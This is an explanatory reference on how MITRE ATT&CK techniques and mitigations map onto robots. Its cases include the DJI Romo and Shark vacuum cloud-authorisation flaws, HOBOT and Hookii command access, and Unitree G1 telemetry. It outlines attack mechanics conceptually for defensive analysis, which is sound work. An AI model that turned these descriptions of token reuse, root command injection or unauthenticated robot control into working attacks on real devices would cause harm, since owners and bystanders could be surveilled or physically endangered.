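# Applying MITRE ATT&amp;CK to robots and AI-enabled devices: which attack techniques and defences carry over

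## What ATT&amp;CK records, and what a robot is made of

MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a free public catalogue of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American not-for-profit research organisation, maintains it, and security teams use it as a shared vocabulary. If an analyst writes "T1078.001" in an intrusion report, a reader at another company can look it up and learn that the attacker logged in with a factory-set account.

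*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, revised 2020) traces the catalogue to internal exercises in which one MITRE team imitated known intruders on a live part of the organisation's own network while another tried to catch them. Both teams needed the same list of behaviours. The first version, from September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows. MITRE published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques, then added Macs, Linux and phones in 2017 and industrial control systems in 2020. In a 2022 survey cited by MITRE (2026), more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security operations strategy.

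ATT&CK has no section for robots. But robot vacuums, humanoids, factory arms and drones all contain computers that people can hack, and researchers who hack them often describe the attack using ATT&CK techniques and defences that MITRE wrote for office networks, phones and power plants. Whether those techniques accurately describe an attack on a robot, and whether anyone could apply the defences, depends on what an ATT&CK entry contains and what a robot is made of.

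### The three matrices

MITRE divides ATT&CK into three tables, called matrices. Enterprise is the largest and covers computers running Windows, macOS or Linux, along with network equipment and cloud services. Mobile covers Android and iOS. ICS, for industrial control systems, covers the equipment that runs power grids, waterworks and factories.

Each column of a matrix is a tactic, an aim the attacker has at one stage of an attack. The techniques listed under it are ways to achieve that aim. For instance, Collection is the tactic of gathering information, and Video Capture (T1125) is one technique for it. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which are numbered with a suffix. A technique that serves several aims can appear under several tactics. The ICS matrix has two tactics that the Enterprise matrix lacks. Inhibit Response Function covers disabling a plant's safety systems, and Impair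 Process Control covers changing how its machinery runs.

The current release is v20, of 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October gives these counts:

| | Enterprise | Mobile | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Techniques | 227 | 78 | 78 |
| Sub-techniques | 479 | 47 | 26 |
| Mitigations | 44 | 13 | 53 |
| Attacker groups | 178 | 20 | 14 |
| Campaigns | 57 | 3 | 10 |

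The Enterprise matrix draws on reports about 178 named groups of attackers and the ICS matrix on 14, so the matrix closest to machines that move also has the least evidence about attackers.

ATT&CK also lists mitigations, which Strom and colleagues define as configurations, tools or processes that can prevent a technique from working. MITRE describes them as general categories and does not recommend products. Each matrix has its own set. The 13 in the Mobile matrix include User Guidance (M1011), telling users what to refuse or avoid, and Enterprise Policy (M1012), rules that an organisation enforces on phones through management software. Both come up again in the discussion of robot vacuums.

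An ATT&CK technique is broader than a software flaw. Individual flaws are numbered in a separate public system, CVE, and many flaws can map to one technique. Strom and colleagues discuss SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands through a badly written web form. They made it a detail within the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application instead of a separate entry, because attackers use it for the same purpose as other attacks on exposed web servers and defenders respond to its variants in much the same way. A newly found flaw in one robot's software would normally also fall under an existing technique.

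### One entry, line by line

Valid Accounts: Default Accounts (T1078.001), from the Enterprise matrix, is worth reading closely because a robot, like an office router, could plausibly have a factory-set password.

The entry begins with its number and name. T1078 is Valid Accounts, in which the attacker logs in with working credentials, and the suffix .001 narrows it to accounts that came with the product. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2020) covers the Guest and Administrator accounts built into Windows, the root user of a cloud service, and the preset logins on network devices and other appliances. It also covers published or stolen private keys that let an attacker connect remotely. The entry lists four aims such a login can serve: getting in, staying in, gaining higher privileges and avoiding detection.

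ATT&CK lists ten platforms, including Windows, macOS, Linux, containers and network devices. None is a robot, camera or household appliance, but a robot whose main computer runs Linux falls under the Linux platform.

The entry then lists seven procedure examples, which record particular attackers using the technique. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used a hardcoded database password. A group that MITRE tracks as Ember Bear used default user names and passwords to get into internet-facing security cameras. Ember Bear's intrusions are the closest in the entry to an attack on a robot, because a security camera is a sensor attached to a small networked computer.

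MITRE lists two mitigations. Multi-factor Authentication (M1032) requires more than a password at login. Password Policies (M1027) means changing the default user name and password right after installation, before the device goes into use. Both work only if the owner has a settings page for making these changes. MITRE acknowledges in *Insecure Credentials* (2026), the counterpart entry in the ICS matrix, that some manufacturers sell devices whose user names or passwords nobody can change. The entry lists 18 types of equipment at risk, from programmable controllers to VPN servers, but no robots.

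The entry ends with detection advice, such as watching for remote logins to the root account that use a password instead of a cryptographic key. This advice assumes that someone collects and reads the machine's logs. A company's security team might do that for a server, but for a robot in a living room, usually only the maker could.

### Evidence from real attacks

MITRE admits a technique only when there is evidence that real attackers have used it. MITRE's *Contribute*, the guidance for proposing entries, rules out hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviour known only from red teams, testers who play the attacker for an organisation. The rule used to be looser. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues still accepted published red-team research, reasoning that attackers tend to adopt it, and allowed the editors some discretion over behaviour not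 yet reported in real use.

Most of what the public knows about attacking robots comes from laboratory demonstrations by researchers. Under ATT&CK's current wording, these do not qualify for a new entry, however convincing they are. Readers can therefore infer very little about how vulnerable robots are from the lack of robot techniques in ATT&CK.

Strom and colleagues write that where there are few or no reports of attackers at work, others can use ATT&CK's method to build a similar catalogue, but it will contain theoretical or red-team behaviour and will not be an ATT&CK model. Their example is building control systems. Robots look like the same kind of case, and there is a precedent in telecommunications. *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a review of 417 papers, describes FiGHT, a MITRE framework specific to 5G networks,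 and other researchers' efforts to extend the Mobile matrix to 5G.

The evidence rule also affects how much a mapping proves. If a researcher takes over a robot in a laboratory and labels the steps with eight ATT&CK numbers, each number is backed by reports of similar actions against a server, a phone or a water pump. None of those reports concerns the robot, but a reader who knows ATT&CK's reputation for realism could mistake the list for a record of observed attacks on robots. The labels are still useful because they let a defender who has never seen a robot recognise the steps and find candidate defences. This use of ATT&CK differs from the most common ones in Jiang and colleagues' review, where 126 of the 417 papers deal with intelligence about actual threats and 73 with hunting for intruders who may have got past a system's defences.

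### Why a mapping needs a version number

MITRE revises the catalogue roughly every six months, and technique numbers sometimes change. Until April 2026 the ICS matrix included Unauthorized Command Message (T0855), an obvious choice for describing an attack that makes a machine move. According to MITRE's *Unauthorized Command Message* (2020), the technique covers instructions that make control equipment act outside its intended function or without the conditions that should trigger the action. One example is the Dallas siren incident, in which attackers set off tornado alarms across the city when no tornado was coming.

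MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that v19, released on 28 April 2026, gave the ICS matrix its first sub-techniques and revoked T0855 and eight other entries. Unauthorized Message: Command Message (T1692.001) replaces T0855. The v20 version of MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) keeps the old definition almost word for word and the same six mitigations. The changes are a sentence about attackers who use control devices to store stolen data, a 2026 example in which the group CyberAv3ngers sent commands to controllers through the manufacturers' own programming software, and new detection advice. A 2024 paper that maps a robot attack to T0855 is therefore still right in substance, but T0855 no longer appears in the current matrix.

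Other changes do more damage to old mappings. The same release split the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, and a reader cannot tell from an older mapping to Defense Evasion which of them its author would have chosen. MITRE had not updated all of its own text by August, when the Default Accounts entry still gave Defense Evasion as an aim. MITRE can also restore old entries, as it did in v20 with the Mobile technique Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in v11.

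MITRE's *Version History* links to preserved copies of past releases, so anyone can check a mapping if they know which version it uses. The cases below use v20 technique numbers unless otherwise noted.

### The layers of a robot

*ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) defines a robotic system as one or more general-purpose computers connected to sensors or actuators. An actuator is any device that produces physical motion. To an attacker, a robotic system is a stack of layers, most of which also exist in other machines.

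Sensors such as cameras, microphones, laser rangefinders and satellite-navigation receivers feed an onboard computer, which commonly runs Linux. That computer usually runs many separate programs that send each other messages, perhaps one for the camera, one that tracks objects and one that plans a path. Many robots use ROS 2 for this, a widely used set of robot software, with DDS as the underlying messaging layer. Some of the messages go to a motor controller, a small dedicated computer that turns an instruction like "forward, half a metre per second" into currents in the motors. Outside the robot, the system often includes a phone app connected to the maker's cloud service, which may relay commands, store maps or video and send software updates. Newer machines add an AI model, on board or in the cloud, that turns speech and camera images into actions.

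| Layer | Matrix that MITRE wrote for something similar | Where the similarity ends |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Enterprise and Mobile, for cameras | The entries concern attackers who read a camera |
| Onboard Linux computer | Enterprise | A robot seldom has an administrator watching its logs |
| ROS 2 and DDS messaging | None; ICS comes nearest | ICS assumes a plant network with engineers in charge of it |
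| Motor controller | ICS | The 18 types of equipment include no robot |
| Phone app | Mobile | The defences protect the phone |
| Maker's cloud | Enterprise | Only the maker can apply most of the defences |
| AI model | None of the three in full; MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, and v20 adds some AI techniques to Enterprise | Neither was written around a machine with a body |

The most awkward gap is the layer that carries messages between a robot's programs, for which MITRE has written no matrix. Moulard and colleagues scored each threat to a robot from 1 to 3 on five criteria, including the damage it could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, for a maximum of 15. Three of their five threats to this layer scored the full 15: altering a message, sending one without authorisation, and blocking the channel. Threats to the remote interface, where a phone app or cloud service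 connects, scored between 7 and 11. These scores are judgements from a draft document, not based on a count of incidents, and ATT&CK's evidence rule would exclude most of the listed threats.

In one of their scenarios, a robot follows a person, moving faster the further away the person seems to be, and relies on object-tracking software from another company. If that software is malicious, it can report that the person is far away when they are standing right in front of the robot, which then accelerates into them. The motors, motor controller and path planner all work correctly, but the person is injured, the same kind of outcome as with the industrial arms.

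For threats of this kind, the defences carry over better than the technique. Moulard and colleagues recommend that programs sign or encrypt their messages and check the ones they receive. The ICS entry on command messages has very similar advice under Communication Authenticity (M0802) and Validate Program Inputs (M0818), although its examples are electrical substations and pumping stations. For old controllers that cannot sign messages, MITRE suggests putting a separate protective device or a VPN in front of them. A utility can pay an engineer to do that, but the owner of a consumer robot would usually have to wait for the maker.

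The defences ATT&CK suggests for a camera depend on which matrix is used. The Enterprise technique Video Capture (T1125) covers any camera attached to a computer, and its examples include images that Ember Bear took from security cameras. MITRE's *Video Capture* (2017) states that preventive controls cannot easily stop an attack that abuses normal system features, and its only defensive advice is to look for unfamiliar programs opening the camera. On a robot that steers by camera, some program has the camera open all the time, so a defender would need to know exactly which programs should be using it. The Mobile matrix has its own entry for the same act, T1512. MITRE's *Video Capture* (2019) centres on permission, since an app on Android or iOS can use the camera only if the user agrees. This safeguard works on a phone, but a robot vacuum has no screen on which to ask for permission.

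### Grading the fit

The cases below grade the fit of each mapping as direct, strained or none. A fit is direct when the entry's definition covers the act as written, as Default Accounts covers logging in to a robot's Linux computer with the factory password. A fit is strained when the definition covers the act only if a reader stretches its words, as when "control system assets", MITRE's phrase for industrial equipment, has to include a toy robot dog. The grade is none when no entry in the three matrices describes the act even on a generous reading. Some sensor attacks will probably get this grade, since Moulard and colleagues include people who feed a robot false data through its sensors, whereas both Video Capture entries are about taking data out.

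Whether a technique fits a robot and whether its defences carry over are separate questions. A technique may describe an attack on a robot perfectly while every mitigation listed against it depends on a control panel that the robot lacks. When Strom and colleagues decide whether a behaviour deserves its own entry, they ask, among other things, whether it needs a different set of mitigations from the existing technique. If a technique fits a robot directly but none of its defences work there, the robot version may therefore be a different technique.

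Each case ends with a small table in the format below. The example uses an invented attack in which an intruder logs in to a wheeled household robot with its factory password, watches through its camera and then drives it around.

| Attack step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with the factory password | Valid Accounts: Default Accounts (T1078.001), Enterprise | Direct | Password Policies (M1027); Multi-factor Authentication (M1032) | A new password, if the maker allows one; a second login factor only if the maker builds it in |
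| Watch through the camera | Video Capture (T1125), Enterprise | Direct | None | Nothing to apply |
| Send a movement command to the motor controller | Unauthorized Message: Command Message (T1692.001), ICS | Strained | Communication Authenticity (M0802), among others | Hardly; message signing has to come from the maker |

"Owner" means the person or organisation that bought the robot and uses it. The grades, and the answers in the last column, are this reference's own interpretation unless the case names a source that made the mapping.

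## Robot vacuums: following a home through the maker's cloud

To cover a floor without missing a strip, a robot vacuum builds a map of the rooms and tracks its own position on it. Many models send both to the maker's servers so that the owner can see them in a phone app. Anyone else who can read that data learns the layout of the home and which room the robot is in. The natural ATT&CK label for this is Location Tracking (T1430), from the Mobile matrix. But MITRE wrote that entry for phones, and two flaws from 2026, in the DJI Romo and in Shark vacuums, show how far it applies to robot vacuums.

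### Location Tracking on a phone

MITRE ATT&CK's *Location Tracking* (2017, last revised May 2026) describes an attacker who uses a malicious or hijacked app on a device to track its physical location through the operating system's location functions. On Android, the app needs permission for either rough or precise location. On an iPhone, it has to include a written reason for wanting the location and ask the user, though an attacker with elevated privileges may be able to skip the question.

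One of the entry's 60 examples, the spyware Hornbill, records a new position only when the phone has moved more than 70 metres, so it would not record a robot vacuum's movements around a home.

X-Agent for Android is the example closest to physical harm. According to CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* (2016), a Ukrainian artillery officer wrote an Android app that cut the time needed to aim a D-30 howitzer from minutes to under 15 seconds. From late 2014, a hacking group that CrowdStrike links to Russian military intelligence spread a doctored copy on Ukrainian military forums. The malware could retrieve the phone's messages and rough location, and a gun crew's phone is usually near the gun. CrowdStrike first paired this with a report that Ukraine had lost over 80% of its D-30s, then revised the figure to 15–20% in March 2017. MITRE ATT&CK's *X-Agent for Android* (2017) says only that the data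 could indicate where the artillery was. A robot vacuum's position is similarly useful to an attacker because it reveals something about the people nearby.

MITRE added two sub-techniques in 2022, and neither needs malware on the phone. In Remote Device Management Services (T1430.001), as defined in MITRE ATT&CK's *Location Tracking* (2022), the attacker gets into a phone-finding service such as Apple's Find my iPhone, or into the console a company uses to manage its employees' phones, and looks up the location there. Impersonate SS7 Nodes (T1430.002) exploits SS7, the signalling system that phone companies use to ask each other about subscribers. The attacker poses as part of a phone company's network, asks about a phone number, and eventually learns the nearest cell tower, according to MITRE ATT&CK's other *Location Tracking* entry from 2022.

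ATT&CK lists four mitigations for the main technique. Use Recent OS Version (M1006) relies on newer phone software that makes it harder to give an app constant or exact location access. Interconnection Filtering (M1014) has phone companies check where a query comes from before they answer it. The descriptions of the other two, User Guidance and Enterprise Policy, are narrow, although their names sound as if they would apply to any device.

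In this entry, User Guidance (M1011) means that users should be wary of granting apps intrusive permissions such as location access, protect their account credentials, and turn on multi-factor authentication where they can.

The only Enterprise Policy (M1012) measure that applies here is a phone-management setting. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Enterprise Policy* (2017), if employees who use their own phones for work enrol them in Apple's User Enrollment mode or Android's profile owner mode, the employer cannot see the phone's location. This protects the employee from the employer and from anyone who has broken into the employer's console, but not from a malicious app.

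### The DJI Romo

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones, makes the Romo. Azdoufal used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He also extracted his robot's token, the digital key that gives a user access to that robot's data on the servers.

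The Romo communicates through MQTT, a messaging protocol common in household devices. Each robot sends its messages to a central server, called a broker, under a named topic, and any program subscribed to that topic receives them. A broker should let each token subscribe only to its own robot's topics. DJI's broker accepted Azdoufal's token as genuine but sent him the messages from everyone's robots. Every three seconds, each robot reported its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had covered and the obstacles it had met.

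DJI's servers checked who a user was (authentication) but failed to properly check what that user was allowed to do (authorisation). The company called the flaw a "backend permission validation issue".

Sean Hollister published the original account, The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, on 14 February after watching a live demonstration. Within nine minutes, Azdoufal's laptop had logged 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and over 100,000 of their messages. Hollister then gave Azdoufal the 14-digit serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing in another country. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% battery, and minutes later he had a floor plan with the correct shape and size of each room.

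The evidence about camera access is weaker. DJI had blocked remote control of other people's robots and access to their video before the demonstration, so Hollister saw only the feed from Azdoufal's own Romo, which Azdoufal opened without its security PIN. Azdoufal said he had tested remote control, video and sound earlier with a friend. Gonzague Dambricourt, a French IT executive, used a limited version of the tool to watch his own Romo's camera before he had paired the robot with his phone. DJI accepted that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but said the activity it found came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions".

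News reports give different totals. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* and Fortune (2026) both put the number at nearly 7,000 vacuums, while TechSpot reported more than 10,000 devices. According to The Verge, one laptop logged 6,700 robots in nine minutes, which Hollister rounds to "roughly 7,000", and the total passes 10,000 when it includes DJI's portable power stations, which use the same servers. Power stations do not move around a home, so the best figure for location tracking is about 6,700. The number of robots within reach may have been higher, because that figure counts only those that reported in during the nine minutes.

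DJI repaired the flaw on its own servers, so owners had to do nothing. A patch on 8 February did not reach all the servers, and a second update on 10 February completed the fix. By the next morning, Azdoufal's scanner could find no robots, including his own. DJI said an internal review had discovered the problem in late January, but Azdoufal does not believe this. He also said that DJI had left other flaws open, including the PIN bypass. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, Azdoufal was told of a $30,000 reward, but DJI did not make clear which discovery it was for.

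### Does a maker's cloud count as a device management service?

The main Location Tracking technique does not describe what Azdoufal did, because it requires an app on a compromised device and he installed nothing on anyone else's robot.

Remote Device Management Services (T1430.001) comes much closer. Azdoufal could use DJI's cloud service to locate devices in two ways. A robot's internet address gave the rough area of the home, and the map and status messages gave the room. The definition refers to "mobile devices managed by the service". A vacuum is mobile and DJI's service manages it, but the fit is strained because MITRE lists only Android and iOS as platforms, so the phrase has to be read more literally than MITRE meant it.

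A larger difference is how the attacker gets in. For T1430.001, MITRE advises users to protect their credentials and turn on multi-factor authentication. This makes sense if the attacker signs in as the victim, but Azdoufal signed in as himself.

In that respect the flaw resembles the SS7 sub-technique more. There too, whoever holds the location data releases it without checking whether the requester is entitled to it, and the user is not involved. The matching defence, Interconnection Filtering, is also applied at the operator's end. But the SS7 entry is about phone numbers and cell towers, so it cannot describe a vacuum even on a generous reading. The Romo attack would need a new entry with the other sub-technique's definition and a mitigation similar to Interconnection Filtering. By Strom and colleagues' test, that is a fair argument for treating it as a separate technique.

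### The Shark flaw

Five months later a researcher known as tokay0 published a more serious flaw of the same kind in SharkNinja's vacuums. Each Shark vacuum carries a certificate, a digital key that identifies it to the Amazon cloud service through which it receives commands. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares this arrangement to a private inbox for each vacuum. SharkNinja's rules for the certificates were so broad that anyone with a certificate from one vacuum could send messages to other vacuums' inboxes.

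Reading the certificate off the first vacuum took physical access and a debugging connection, but the attacker can buy that vacuum in a shop. Amazon divides its data centres into separate geographical regions, and the victim's vacuum can be anywhere in the same region as the first.

The messages could also do more than they could on the Romo. According to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*, the inbox contained a field called Exec_Command, and a program on the vacuum ran any text under 1,000 bytes in that field as a command with root access.

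Tokay0 tested this only on vacuums he had bought. He used the certificate from one model to take control of a different model and pull live video from its camera. CyberInsider adds that he drove it around, and that the devices he tested kept a map of the home and stored the Wi-Fi password unencrypted.

The large numbers in the headlines come from 24 hours of traffic that Tokay0 watched in one Amazon region. He counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) replied to a probe in a way that suggested they supported the command feature. He did not break into those vacuums, and he wrote that it was hard to estimate how many devices the flaw affected. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) notes that there is no public evidence of criminals using the flaw.

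Tokay0 reported the flaw on 1 March, and SharkNinja acknowledged it on 12 March. In July the company promised a fix by the 10th but missed that date, and tokay0 published on 13 July. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, dates the patch to 20 July and quotes a security tester who called the flaw a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". As with the Romo, owners had nothing to install, because the fault was in the rules on SharkNinja's side of the cloud. According to CyberInsider, tokay0 also found that an older version of the software, on another Shark vacuum, had stricter permissions, so SharkNinja had apparently set the rules correctly and later loosened them.

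### A window cleaner and a lawnmower

The HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that holds itself to the glass by suction, also tracks its position. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested it with CAI, an AI hacking tool that the Spanish security company Alias Robotics is developing. The team extracted credentials for the robot's cloud service from the HOBOT phone app, and these gave access to a description of all 34 data fields that the robot can exchange. One field carries position data, 126 bytes every 0.7 seconds. That figure comes from the vendor's description rather than a recording of a robot at work, so it is evidence of what the system is designed to send. It does not show that anyone tracked a stranger's robot. A position on a window also reveals less than a floor plan, although it might tell an attacker that somebody is at home.

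The HOBOT's more dangerous weakness is its local Bluetooth connection, which requires no pairing. The team used it to send the robot 16 different commands, including movement and motor control. They warn that someone within Bluetooth range, perhaps 70 metres, could switch off the suction while the robot is on a window.

The same paper describes a case closer to Location Tracking in the ordinary sense. The Hookii Neomow, a robot lawnmower, sent its GPS coordinates every 30 seconds over an unencrypted connection. All Hookii mowers shared one set of credentials for the company's MQTT broker, and the broker's administration page still had its factory login. Through that page, the team listed 267 connected robots and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. ATT&CK's Default Accounts (T1078.001) directly covers the factory login. A new password would have closed that page, but whoever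 ran Hookii's server had to change it.

### Neither mitigation would have stopped the Romo or Shark flaw

Following all of MITRE's User Guidance advice would not have protected a Romo owner in January 2026. The owner would have had no suspicious permission requests to refuse, because Azdoufal's program never ran on the owner's phone or robot. A strong password and a second login factor would not have helped either, because Azdoufal never used the owner's account. The same holds for the Shark vacuums, and in both cases only the maker had granted access, by accident.

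Enterprise Policy fails because its settings exist only in management software for phones, and no such software covered the robots. Even on a phone, the setting hides the location from the employer, whereas here another customer had too much access.

In the Mobile matrix, MITRE also recommends that app developers encrypt their traffic (Encrypt Network Traffic, M1009). DJI said the Romo's connection to its servers had always been encrypted. Encryption protects messages from eavesdroppers in transit, but Azdoufal received them from the server as a recognised customer.

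The repairs that worked changed what each key could access. ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix has a similar mitigation, User Account Management (M1018), which includes limiting what an account can reach. A security engineer at DJI could have used it, but a reader who starts from Location Tracking, the technique that best describes the harm, won't find M1018 among its mitigations.

D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, does not fill the gap. It links defences to attack techniques through artifacts, the digital objects that an attack touches, such as files or network traffic. Its page for *Location Tracking* (T1430) lists no artifacts and invites readers to contribute some, so it leads to no defences for phones either.

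The detection advice is also written for phones. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Location Tracking* (2025) suggests looking for an app that is not on an approved list and requests the phone's location more than once a minute, which it treats as continuous surveillance. A Romo normally reported to DJI every three seconds, so the rule, if applied to robot vacuums, would flag all of them all the time. It would still miss the Romo flaw, because the robots behaved as usual while someone else read their messages. Detecting the flaw would have required noticing one customer's token subscribing to thousands of robots, which only DJI could see.

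### What guidance and policy can still do

User Guidance covers more than its text under Location Tracking suggests. MITRE ATT&CK defines it as any guidance to users about configuration settings or risky behaviour, and robot vacuum owners have some settings worth changing. While the Shark flaw was still open, Malwarebytes advised owners to turn off remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi if they did not need its smart features. Disconnecting it would have worked, since a vacuum that never contacts the cloud cannot receive a stranger's commands through it. But owners would have lost the use of the phone app, and probably much of the reason for buying that model. They also had to know about the flaw, and SharkNinja had posted nothing about it as of 16 July.

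A separate Wi-Fi network for household gadgets, which Modern Robotics & A.I. recommends, is a smaller sacrifice for the owner and helps protect the other devices in the home. The Wi-Fi password stored on a Shark vacuum would then give access only to the gadget network, and an attacker with root access on the vacuum would have a harder time reaching the family's laptops. But the camera footage and the map would remain exposed, because the vacuum would still send them over the internet. The separation would be incomplete for the Hookii mower, which also has its own cellular modem that bypasses the home network.

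Switching off the camera helps if the switch is physical. The Romo had a PIN for its video, but Azdoufal got around it on his own robot. Tape over the lens does not depend on DJI's servers, though a vacuum that steers by camera may not clean very well with its lens covered. Neither a physical switch nor tape hides the floor plan.

Organisations can also decide which robots to buy. This may be the strongest measure available to an office or a government department, though Enterprise Policy (M1012) does not cover it. The US Army ordered its members to stop using DJI drones in 2017, and the Federal Communications Commission later banned imports of new DJI models. TechSpot reports that the commission's restrictions are why the Romo is not on sale in the United States.

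Rules based on testing would work better than rules based on country of origin. A ban on Chinese robots would have kept out the Romo but let in the Shark, whose flaw allowed root access and may have affected far more devices. The Verge mentions that South Korean government agencies examined robot vacuums in 2025 and found flaws in models from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal that could expose camera feeds or photos, while Samsung, LG and Roborock did well. Even good tests might miss an overly permissive server rule, particularly if the maker loosens it after the test, as SharkNinja may have done. A buyer could ask the maker to show that one device's credential cannot open another's data, and to commit to a deadline for repairs. Both makers eventually fixed their servers, but buyers cannot count on this, since only about half of published robot flaws have a confirmed fix.

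Enterprise Policy, as MITRE defines it, still has one small use here. To keep a vacuum maker's app off work phones, a company can set its management software to allow only approved apps. This protects the phones but not the robot.

Robots could instead be built to ask permission, so that User Guidance applies. Some evidence suggests that people want this. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 adults in the United States in March and April 2024. The 12 women and 7 men had an average age of 46, and all owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers described a home robot that could recognise faces and voices, map rooms and connect to the internet. They based it on features of five real products and falsely told participants that a company was developing it. They did not mention privacy until the last part of the interview, so that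 participants would raise it themselves if it worried them.

Participants wanted physical privacy controls and a visible sign when the robot was collecting data. For a robot used with children, they wanted complete control over the data and preferred the robot to ask each time before using a child's data. The sample was small, most participants were highly educated, and most had never used such a robot, so the study is better evidence of what people might ask for than of how common each preference is.

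Not everything on their wish list would have helped against the Romo or Shark flaw. A permission request on the robot would not have protected the maps, because the owner had good reason to allow mapping and the maps were already on the server. A physical camera shutter would have blocked the video, and a recording light wired directly to the camera could at least have warned someone in the room. Hardware controls are therefore a better model for robots than the permission prompts on phones.

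The table maps the steps of the four cases. In the last column, "maker" means that only the company running the servers or writing the robot's software could apply the mitigation.

| Attack step | Technique | Fit | Listed mitigation | Could the owner apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the token or certificate from a robot the attacker bought (Romo, Shark) | Steal Application Access Token (T1635), Mobile | Strained; the key belongs to the attacker's own device | User Guidance (M1011) | No; the victim has no part in it |
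| Use that key to reach other owners' robots (Romo, Shark) | Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), Enterprise | Direct | Update Software (M1051), among others | No; maker |
| Log in to the broker with its factory password (Hookii) | Valid Accounts: Default Accounts (T1078.001), Enterprise | Direct | Password Policies (M1027) | No; maker |
| Follow a robot, or read its map, through the cloud (Romo, Hookii) | Location Tracking: Remote Device Management Services (T1430.001), Mobile | Strained | User Guidance (M1011); Enterprise Policy (M1012) | The login advice, yes, but it has no effect here; the policy, no |
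| Watch through the camera (Romo, Shark) | Video Capture (T1125), Enterprise | Direct | None | Nothing listed; covering the lens works |
| Listen through the microphone (Romo) | Audio Capture (T1429), Mobile | Strained | User Guidance (M1011) | No; the robot asks for no permission |
| Run commands with root access (Shark) | Command and Scripting Interpreter: Unix Shell (T1059.004), Enterprise | Direct | Execution Prevention (M1038) | No; maker |
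| Read the stored Wi-Fi password (Shark) | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files (T1552.001), Enterprise | Direct | Restrict File and Directory Permissions (M1022), among others | No; a separate network limits the damage |
| Drive the robot (Romo, Shark, HOBOT) | Unauthorized Message: Command Message (T1692.001), ICS | Strained | Communication Authenticity (M0802), among others | No; maker |

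## The Unitree G1 humanoid: data sent to the manufacturer

The researchers objected to what Unitree itself was collecting through the G1 humanoid, whereas in the Romo and Shark vacuum cases a flaw let a stranger reach data the makers held.

Unitree, a Chinese company better known for its robot dogs, sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). In September 2025 Alias Robotics, whose team tested the HOBOT window cleaner, released a long technical report on the G1, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), and a short brief on it that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote with two outside researchers. Both call the robot a Trojan horse that sends sensor data to China, but the messages the team captured support a narrower claim.

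### Reading the messages before encryption

The G1 encrypts what it sends, so someone recording its traffic from outside learns only where the data goes and how much is sent. The Alias team took the robot apart, got into its Linux computer, copied the files and watched the programs run. A probe on SSL_write, the function a program calls to hand a message to the encryption software, then let them copy each message just before it was encrypted. This is good evidence of what the robot sent, but the published capture covers only ten minutes, on 9 September 2025.

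Within five seconds of the robot starting up, two of its programs had connected to two outside servers over MQTT, the messaging protocol that the Romo also uses. One reports the robot's condition, and the other handles software updates and receives commands. A supervising program restarts either of them if it stops, and both reconnect automatically after an interruption. A third program, which handles spoken conversation, kept a separate connection to another server and did not check that server's identity.

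The status program sent a report every 300 seconds, as specified by its ReportInterval setting. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes of structured text. In the sample that Mayoral-Vilches published, the battery is at 44% and its temperature sensors read between 32 and 35 degrees. The sample also includes the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joint motors, the programs running, and the processor and memory load.

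An engineer at Unitree could use these reports to spot a failing battery. An outsider who obtained them could work out when the robot is in use and whether its voice and vision programs are switched on. The published contents include no sound, pictures, maps or coordinates.

### Sound and images: what the team inferred

The robot's software has channels for sound, video, laser scans and satellite positions. A voice program keeps the microphones on and passes the sound to other programs over DDS, the robot's internal messaging layer. The camera's video travels the same way, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also found a software library for streaming video to Amazon's cloud. Laser scans and satellite positions also circulate inside the robot. In their brief, they call these "observed surveillance channels", but acknowledge that their "limited telemetry inspection" did not confirm surveillance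 through them. A robot needs such sensor data to answer spoken questions and avoid furniture, so the channels alone don't show that Unitree is spying on anyone.

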